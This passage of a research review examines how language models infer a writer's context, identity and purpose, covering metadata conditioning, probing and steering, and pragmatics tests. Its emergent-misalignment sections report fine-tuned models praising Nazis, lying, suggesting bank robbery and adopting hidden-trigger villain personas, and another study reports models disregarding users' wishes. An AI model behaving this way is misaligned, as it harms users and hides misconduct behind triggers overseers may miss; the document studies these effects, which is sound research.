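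The people writing captions could see what they left out. When Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 photographs, asking them to mention what was absent raised the share of captions that did so from 2 to 52 per cent. The study concerns models that learn from pictures and captions, and the prediction that no practical amount of data would be enough is an extrapolation. But the study does show that scale helps only where the omitted fact has left some trace that a larger model can detect.

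### The rest of the document, and other documents

The most obvious place to look for missing context is earlier in the same text. In 2022, Andreas identified the context window, the text a model can take in at once, as a limit on modelling writers. Context windows then held a few thousand tokens, far too few for everything a person believes and wants. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which is enough for years of somebody's letters. Other developers have since released models with windows as large.

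A model that can read a whole correspondence may still fail to connect the letters in it. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no distinctive words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. Newer models may do better, but unstated context usually poses the same difficulty, because the earlier letter that explains a remark need not use the same words.

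Other people's accounts of the same events can also fill a gap. A match report that never mentions the rain may be in the same corpus as a supporter's complaint about getting soaked. Pretraining does not normally present the two together. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, blocked the model from attending across document boundaries because this made training faster and improved the results. One document can then affect how the model interprets another only through the model's weights.

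This can work. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues further trained a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then state that the city was Paris, although no single document said so. They found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden facts were more complicated. Their documents also shared the city's code, whereas the match report and the complaint may share nothing that shows they are about the same afternoon.

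### Traces of the author

A writer's choice of words carries information about the writer. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to identify which of 13 authors had written a *Guardian* article. The probes used the model's activations after at most 100 tokens, and those trained on the later layers were correct on every held-out article. The researchers call the task relatively easy, and journalists often return to the same subjects, so the probes may have relied on topic as well as style.

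In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to guess attributes such as age, sex, occupation, income and location from the posts of 520 Reddit users. In their best-known example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, and GPT-4 infers the city. Across all the attributes, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95 per cent of the time.

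The correct answers came from human annotators who had read the posts, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers. They don't measure how often an average post reveals its writer's attributes, because annotators can't label an attribute that left no clue. Real posts are also too private to publish. Yukhymenko and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, therefore had language models write comments as invented people, whose attributes were known from the start. They tested 18 models on these comments and reached the same general conclusions.

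Attributes of this kind are part of the context C. If a reader knows that a letter about the ring road comes from a pensioner in Mill Lane, some intents become more likely than others before the reader sees her argument. But these likelihoods are based on averages over similar people. If she is the one pensioner in the lane who wants the road, correctly inferring her age and address will make the reader's first guess about her purpose worse.

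### Putting the source back

Some written context never reaches the model because developers usually strip each web page of its address, author and date before training. The model then sees a page with the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Tim Cook, the head of Apple, without any label showing that they come from different kinds of source. Gao and colleagues put the site's name back at the top of each page, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict only the page itself. In the sum over writers, this gives the model part of z, so it can learn how text from each kind of source continues without first having to infer the kind of source.

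A model trained only on text with addresses does badly without them, so Gao and colleagues removed the addresses for the last tenth of training. After training on 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 per cent for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the method needed a third less data. It also helped at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though each result comes from a single training run.

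When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, so the addresses did not have to mean anything. The benefit came from the information that certain pages belong together. The actual addresses do matter when someone uses the finished model. It scored 7.3 percentage points higher on one test of common sense when the question followed a trivia site's address than when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

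Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that full page addresses saved data. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. Broad labels for topic and quality did not speed up training, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe and saw no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

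In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that earlier labels for quality and topic had been too coarse. Quality scores in steps of a tenth of a point helped as much as the page's URL, and more specific topic labels helped somewhat less. They also put labels at the end of the page, so that the model had to infer them from the text. Detailed topic labels placed there reduced the data needed by a fifth.

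Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain why the length of the prompt matters. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars built in five levels, with a choice between two sets of rules at each level. That makes 2⁵ = 32 grammars. Labels on half of the training strings revealed some or all of the five choices. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without labels, and checked whether they completed it grammatically:

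| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Probes showed the same pattern. After five symbols, they could recover information about the grammar from the model trained without labels, but did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels. The difference had mostly disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols. A likely reason is that a model that reads the answer off a label gets less practice at inferring it from a few symbols. Average prediction loss did not differ between the models, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have missed the weaker early inference.

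This result is awkward for recovering intent, because many of the hard cases are short. A model trained with labels might do better on a long letter and worse on a note that says "Not today", but none of these studies tested that. A web address identifies a site, not a purpose, the benchmarks mostly test factual knowledge and common sense, and the gains are around one percentage point.

### Writing out the missing reasoning

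A page of mathematics may leave out steps that its author worked out on scrap paper. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat such a page as the compressed result of longer reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage, then trained a model of about a billion parameters on the passages together with these reconstructions. The model scored 25.4 per cent on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the same amount of raw text.

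Some of that gain could be knowledge that GPT-4o-mini passed on to its student. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the small model write the thoughts itself. For a passage x, the model proposes several candidate thoughts z, and the procedure picks one at random with weights

weight of z ∝ p(z, x) / q(z | x)

The numerator is the model's probability for the thought followed by the passage, so it is high if the thought is plausible and the passage follows from it. The denominator is the probability that the model would propose this thought after reading the passage. Dividing by it prevents a thought from being chosen just because the model tends to propose it. The researchers then train the model on the chosen thoughts and repeat the process. The model improved for at least three rounds, and more candidate thoughts per passage gave larger gains. *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang and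 colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler version to as many as 100 billion tokens, using thoughts from an existing model, and reported that this made training about three times as data-efficient.

These scores measure how well the trained model solves problems, not whether the author of a page had the thoughts in question. The weights don't test this either, since they favour any thought from which the passage follows naturally. In mathematics the difference hardly matters, because a valid missing step is useful whoever thought of it. It matters more for a resignation letter, because several motives could lie behind the same polite paragraph, and a model that trains on its own guesses could become confident in the most common one.

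### Who said it, and whether it is true

While these methods all add context to a text, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes changing what the text counts as evidence for. If a corpus contains the sentence "The ring road eased traffic", the system should treat the fact that somebody wrote it as observed, and infer whether the road eased traffic as a separate, hidden variable. This proposal is part of the design for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain what it observes, including what people say, without imitating people or trying to please them.

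Older programs show the problem that this addresses, which is that counting assertions mostly measures what people like to assert. Knext, a system that Gordon and Van Durme describe, extracted general claims from millions of sentences. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. When people rated a sample of its claims, they rated those it had found at least twice higher than those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference.

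Once the system treats a sentence as an act by someone, Bayes' rule takes the speaker into account:

P(claim is true | s wrote it) ∝ P(s writes it | claim is true) × P(claim is true)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the ring road eased traffic. The councillor who proposed it would say so with probability 0.9 if it had and 0.8 if it had not. A resident who opposed the road would admit it with probability 0.3 if it had and 0.01 if it had not. The councillor's statement raises the probability that traffic eased to 53 per cent, while the resident's raises it to 97 per cent. Because the councillor would probably have said the same thing either way, his statement is better evidence of what he wants than of what happened to the traffic.

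A reader can estimate the numbers for each speaker if other evidence shows how often such people are right and the text gives some idea of who is speaking. The second condition brings back the problems with labels and traces of the author. If everyone in a corpus repeats the same falsehood and no other evidence bears on it, marking each sentence as somebody's assertion won't expose the error. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. The experiments with web addresses test one small part of the idea, marking where a statement came from, but the model still predicts the statement as before and isn't asked to judge whether it is true.

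### What left no trace

Suppose the woman who wrote "Not today" on her neighbour's door was putting off a visit because she had been crying, and never told anyone. A longer context window would not help, because there is no other note to include. A friend would have learned something from her handwriting, but a transcription loses it. A source label could record that the note came from a door, and a reconstruction of her thought would probably be that she was busy. On Cheng and Cotterell's analysis, only the situation could have supplied her reason.

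In such cases a model can offer the usual explanation. Reporting bias makes this a better guess than it sounds, because writers tend to mention what is unusual. The errors are then concentrated among people whose circumstances were unusual and who didn't say so. In the example of the Canadian citizens, of the articles that mention no birthplace, one in 18 is about somebody born abroad, and a larger corpus can't show which ones.

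## Evidence that models infer a writer's purpose and use it

Training a model to predict text rewards it for picking up any traces a writer's purpose leaves in the text, but doesn't guarantee that it will find them. Researchers have therefore looked for writers' purposes in the numbers that trained models compute, and have changed those numbers to see what happens. They have also trained models on the same answers paired with requests that suggest different purposes.

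### Reading an internal state and changing it

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Write h for such a list. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For a probe that tries to tell whether a writer wants criticism, the formula is

P(wants criticism | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

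Researchers fit the probe's parameters, w and b, on texts whose writers' wishes they know, then test the probe on other texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that they keep the probe simple so that it does not learn the task itself.

The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes how researchers use such directions for steering as well as for measurement. While the model is writing, they add a multiple of a direction v to its activations:

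new h = h + α × v

A model may not use all the information that a probe can read, so *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats probing only as a test of whether information is present. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), probes recovered the beliefs that an ideal Bayesian assistant would hold before and after seeing new evidence. The probes could not show whether these beliefs affected the models' predictions, so the researchers then changed the beliefs directly.

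Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will change its text, so researchers need to compare the result with steering of the same strength in random directions. Even if the chosen direction has the expected effect, the model may not have been relying on it before the intervention.

### Reviews, beakers and Professor Smith

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. Andreas treats their experiment as a real-world counterpart to his encyclopedia, since reviewers disagree with one another but each review usually expresses a single attitude. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked that attitude. On film reviews, this unit alone predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Holding the same unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write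 favourable or unfavourable reviews.

However, a reviewer's attitude can be read fairly directly from words such as "love" and "refund". A disappointed customer and a rival seller posing as one could write the same review, and the unit would have the same value for both. Andreas counts expressing a positive or negative attitude as a relatively low-level communicative intention.

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas looked for beliefs in two language models, BART and T5, by giving them texts from adventure games and simple laboratory instructions. They trained linear probes to read an object's state from the activations at the words that mention it. The probes were up to 97 per cent accurate, even on facts that the text implied but did not state. They could also distinguish what the text had left open from what it had ruled out. When the researchers edited a beaker's representation to make it represent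 an empty beaker, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Other researchers found that models of that period had trouble with negation and with tracking which object a phrase referred to.

An experiment can separate a person's beliefs from the facts of a story only if that person is wrong about something. Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3, in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. These are single samples, and Andreas also shows the same model failing. In a story about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, the model wrote that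 her mother had always made it for her.

The third early result concerns goals. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, for instance because of an urban legend or a popular misunderstanding. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the prompt presented the answers as the work of a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to tell the truth, the share of truthful answers rose to 58 per cent. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the share fell below 20 per cent.

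Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so the models must already have been able to give some truthful answers that they did not give by default. Describing the supposed writer made those answers more likely. The helpful prompt combined a character, a stated aim and examples of truthful answers, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered most. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42 per cent of the answers were wrong.

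### Tracking a hidden source

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested whether off-the-shelf models track a hidden source that is new to them. It used sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and produce symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal reader of a sequence updates a probability for each state after every symbol. These probabilities play the same role as p(z | prefix) in the sum over writers.

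Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations. The researchers compared the probes with the alternative that a model tracks only how likely each next symbol is. For some processes, the state probabilities contain much more information than the next-symbol probabilities, and for others little or no more. The probes outperformed the alternative by more where the theory predicted a larger difference. The models therefore kept information about the source beyond what they needed to predict the next symbol, presumably because later symbols depended on it. The state of a random process is very different from a human purpose, but recovering a purpose would require this kind of inference.

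### A finished birdhouse

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a more everyday kind of purpose. People who show off something they have made may want recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote two messages about each of 60 objects. Both messages about a birdhouse end with the same words, presenting it and saying that it works now. Only an earlier clause differs. In one message the sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share such things, and in the other the sender asks for blunt criticism before publishing.

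Kwon trained a linear probe on the model's activations just before its reply, using seven of eight wordings of each wish, and tested it on the eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose from 74 per cent at layer 6 to 100 per cent at layer 24 of 36. A classifier that only counted words scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. The probe also reached 100 per cent in five other models. It reached 99 per cent in the base versions of two models, so these models had learned to represent the wish before post-training.

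In these messages, though, the sender more or less states the wish. The probe shows that the model recognises the same wish in different words, which is easier than working out an unstated one. Word counting is also a weak baseline, because a model that merely treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as similar could beat it. The probe might also have detected only whether a message made an explicit request, since only the senders who wanted criticism made one. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which the others asked the model to just celebrate with them. The probe's best accuracy was still at least 95 per cent in each of four models, compared with 69 per cent for word counts.

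In a harder version, the senders did not state their wish. One mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, and another that it was going into a portfolio. Across the six models, probes identified the likely wish 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for word counts. A birthday is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probes might have detected warmth rather than the wish. Kwon checked this by training probes on warm messages of both kinds and testing them on neutral ones. They scored 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 63 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the Qwen result is good evidence that the probe detected more than warmth, but the Llama result is much weaker evidence.

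### Recognising a wish and disregarding it

When senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B replied accordingly only 65 per cent of the time, although the probe detected this wish perfectly. Otherwise, it offered unrequested feedback. Kwon scored the replies automatically using a list of phrases. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and their majority verdict matched the automatic score 88 per cent of the time.

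Kwon then tried to steer the model towards recognition. The obvious direction, from the average activation for one wish to the average for the other, did not work at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. The probe's own weights did work at layer 30. As Kwon increased the push, the share of replies that respected the wish rose from 65 to 82 and then 98 per cent. A still larger push made the replies incoherent. The other models varied:

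| Model | Respects the wish for recognition | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often failed to follow the wish, and steering clearly improved them. The other three mostly followed it without steering. Kwon chose the layer for each model by trying several on the same messages used for testing, which could make steering look better than it is. For two of the first three models, Kwon repeated the procedure using one set of objects to choose the layer and another to test it, and steering still improved the results.

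It is less clear what the steering changed. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models mostly stopped giving any. The share of replies with feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one and from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, whereas in Llama it fell from 68 to 42 per cent. A direction that only suppressed feedback would have much the same effect. Kwon argues against this reading because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and Kwon estimated the second direction from a small and uneven set of replies.

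Steering along the learned direction also changed replies only slightly more than the strongest random direction did. In Qwen2.5-3B, 17 of 24 replies offered feedback when Kwon steered towards criticism and 3 did when Kwon steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference among 48 random directions was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15. Kwon also tested whether models distinguish people who want a difficulty heard from people who want it solved, when neither says so. Probes could distinguish them with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for word counts, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one. The evidence that models represent these wishes is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone has found the mechanism that acts on them.

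A model might recognise a user's wish and still disregard it, because the reply it has to produce depends on the assistant's habits as well as on what the user wants. If assistants usually offer feedback, a model can correctly represent that this user doesn't want any and still predict that the assistant will offer it. Kwon likewise suggests that some models may be more inclined to offer feedback. In Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about the sender's wish raised the share of suitable replies to 93 per cent. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent, perhaps because the model took the hint as encouragement to help.

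Kwon is an independent researcher, and no other group has repeated the work yet. The messages are short and mostly come from templates, and Kwon also wrote the 23 that don't. The experiments cover only open models, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed ones, and none has more than 32 billion parameters.

### The same insecure code for two purposes

Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a chosen dataset, provides a different kind of evidence. What a model learns from an answer may depend on what sort of writer would give it.

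In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. In every example, the assistant wrote code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and didn't warn the user about it. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

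Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on four models. They asked each model eight open questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
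| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so some of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself. Insecure code lowered the score much further in every model.

Another of Betley and colleagues' control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), kept the assistant's insecure answers but changed the requests. The users now asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misconduct on the usual questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that one can explain the assistant's behaviour here without assuming malicious intentions.

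A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a reader of these conversations starts with a probability of 1 per cent that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in half its answers, and a well-meaning one does so by accident in one answer in a hundred. One hole that nobody requested raises the probability of malice to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If a teacher has asked for the hole, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent.

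The training algorithm only makes the insecure answers more probable, and the model does not carry out this calculation during training. But one way to make those answers more probable is to make the model write as a malicious character would. The relevant purpose is the one held by the assistant in the conversations, not by the researchers who compiled them. The researchers wanted to study the effects of training, and nothing in the dataset indicated this.

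### Characters learnt from text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write. Under the persona selection model (Marks and colleagues, 2026), as *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a language model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then acts as evidence that the assistant is a different sort of character.

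Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the training data did not have to be code. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice they had generated about any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it misbehave broadly, while good advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered someone who needed money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This would fit the model inferring deceit, but the researchers excluded absurd answers from their count, and obviously wrong advice led to more of those.

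Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They had trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each one. The ten features that controlled misconduct most strongly included one they named the "toxic persona". According to Costa and Vicente, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues found that increasing this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and that reducing it in the misbehaving models lessened their misconduct.

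Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises whole answers, to train a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. After they rewarded it for insecure code or bad advice, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The model must have had these characters already, because the new training gave it only numerical rewards and no examples of villainous writing.

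Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering well-behaved models with single features produced misconduct in up to 62 per cent of answers. To trace the features' origins, they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm. This is the closest link so far between a character in ordinary text and a feature that controls what a model writes.

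### Explaining bad behaviour away

If fine-tuning changes a model by suggesting a malicious character, giving the model another explanation for the same answers should weaken the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction before each training example that called for the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In a harmless trial, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capitals, preceded by an instruction to always speak Spanish. The model then answered new questions in English but often kept the capitals.

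They then placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but the broad misconduct almost disappeared. Tan and colleagues suggest that without this sentence, a model detects malign intent in the data and shifts away from its usual character. The sentence explains the intent, so the character does not need to change.

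In the control experiments, a more specific instruction, which described an assistant whose code often contains a subtle error, also worked. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors failed, even though it appeared in the training data as regularly as the successful instructions did. The meaning of the instruction mattered, because the placebo should have confined the misconduct equally well if the model had simply learned to misbehave whenever a familiar opening appeared.

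Related experiments support the same conclusion. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment on models that had learned to cheat on tasks and had begun to misbehave more widely. The wider misconduct disappeared when researchers used documents like those in pretraining to train away the association between cheating and bad character. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed inoculation prompting independently, found that instructions gave better protection if they elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to elicit the behaviour they name, possibly because the untrained model refuses to comply.

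Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, although the training data had no evident harmful purpose. The instruction about a malicious assistant reduced the misbehavior in this case as well. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model somehow detects malice in the data. The model may instead have inferred a character who rejects what most people approve of. The result would then be evidence that models infer a writer's persona, rather than the writer's purpose.

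### Simpler explanations

The educational dataset differs from the original in two ways, since its users ask for the insecure code and also give a good reason for it. For a model that has learnt to follow instructions, the requested code would be unsurprising whatever the reason. Tan and colleagues propose surprise as a mechanism, because training has little left to change if an answer is already probable after the prompt. On this account, the model must still use the user's request to predict the reply, even if it doesn't infer a malicious writer.

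A more serious alternative is that the models rely on a shortcut tied to the prompt's wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on the educational dataset and found that they almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, which also stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. With the note, GPT-4o models trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time.

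The result for GPT-4.1 is hard to explain by inference about purpose alone. If the model had understood that the assistant was helping a teacher, a question from a teacher should not have brought out misconduct. The model seems to have learned, in part, to behave badly in conversations that resemble the training data. Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show the same pattern. When 90 per cent of the training examples for GPT-4o contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, the model seemed well behaved on plain questions, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when an instruction asked it to format them like Python code.

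Inoculation can also leave such triggers behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without an instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name. With the original instruction, they nearly always did. Some also did so often when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, which means the opposite but shares most of its words with the original instruction. Tan and colleagues had also found that "You are malicious" protected a model better than "You are evil", although the two mean nearly the same.

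Yet a shortcut explains what triggers the misconduct better than it explains the content of that misconduct. The educational dataset contained only insecure code, so a model that merely linked its wording to its answers should have responded to the class note with more insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues left out answers that contained code and still found broad misconduct, such as a remark that women belong in the kitchen. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", complete characters that appear only when the prompt contains certain cues. Such a model can write as a villain in one format and as a helpful assistant in another, so it lacks the stable aims that Millière and Buckner expect of someone with intentions of their own.

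Damage to the model may explain another part of the effect. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. It also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. They propose that the training blurs a model's distinctions between characters and also makes a dark one more prominent. Training on secure code had a similar but weaker effect, with 48 per cent extreme answers, so not all of the blurring comes from the malicious content.

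A cleaner experiment would change the user's purpose while keeping the wording of the request nearly the same. The answers would still contain insecure code, but half the users would want it to teach a class and the other half to steal from the students. If the model infers purposes, training on the second half should corrupt it more, even though an assistant that followed instructions would write the same code for both.

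## Tests of whether models grasp what a speaker meant

Outsiders cannot examine the activations of a closed model, but they can give it a conversation, ask what somebody meant and score the answer. Researchers have mainly used this method to test whether models can work out what a speaker meant but didn't say, and whether they can keep track of what somebody knows or believes. What researchers can conclude from a score about learning from text depends on whether the model is a base model, and most models people use are not.

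### Answers that never say yes or no

Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." Most people take this as a no. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested language models on 600 exchanges of this kind. They gave each exchange two possible endings, "which means yes" and "which means no", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct one the higher probability. Probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models wrote their answers instead. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.2 per cent. Some of people's mistakes were on exchanges with more than one reasonable reading.

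Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored between 51 and 61 per cent. Most of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, which were trained further on varied requests paired with good answers, scored just over 70 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 81.8. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this ability, though it might at a much larger scale.

OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained its models, so the tuned ones may have differed from the base models in other ways. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model that differed only in instruction tuning. Without examples, the base version scored 58.5 per cent and the tuned version 60.2. With five examples, they scored 65.1 and 75.4. Most of the tuned model's improvement came with the first example, and it did just as well when the researchers labelled the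 examples "yes" or "no" at random, so the examples had mainly shown it what form the answer should take. A low score without examples can therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the format, and the ten-point gap with five examples is a better estimate of what tuning added.

GPT-4 scored 86.5 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it", meaning that there is one. GPT-4 had got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt, but with written reasoning it got five of the six right. It still did worse on replies that depend heavily on context, such as turning down a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early", than on replies such as "some", which nearly always suggests "not all". People also found the context-dependent replies harder.

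### Irony and indirect requests

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer represents a different mistake, because a yes-or-no test can't show how a model went wrong. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The correct answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. The literal answer is that she wants to know his plans, and the other two are loosely related to the scene. In another question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father remarks ironically, "Oh, it is so pleasant here."

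The test covered seven kinds of inference, with 20 to 40 questions each, and 374 people provided the human baseline. The best of the seven models came close to people on some kinds. Overall, the models did worst on jokes, irony and replies that break a rule of conversation, as when a woman is asked about the man she was with and replies by praising the coffee. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model from the GPT-3.5 family, picked the right punchline 55 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it tended to choose the literal answer, which was also people's most common mistake.

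Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. For both people and models, accuracy fell most on irony and much less on indirect requests and metaphors. Even without a story, "I am getting cold" is a familiar way to ask for something, but a remark about a pleasant car journey could be sincere. In a third version, they kept the stories but shuffled the words. The three best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor, so they may have relied partly on which words appeared in a story and less on what happened in it. No people took the shuffled version, so we don't know how much their accuracy would have fallen.

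The study can't show how much of this ability comes from text alone. Its only base model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which did no better than guessing.

### What pretraining supplies

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues repeated Ruis and colleagues' yes-or-no test on newer base models, without giving the models examples. The table combines their scores with the earlier ones and with a 2026 result for one of Google's models.

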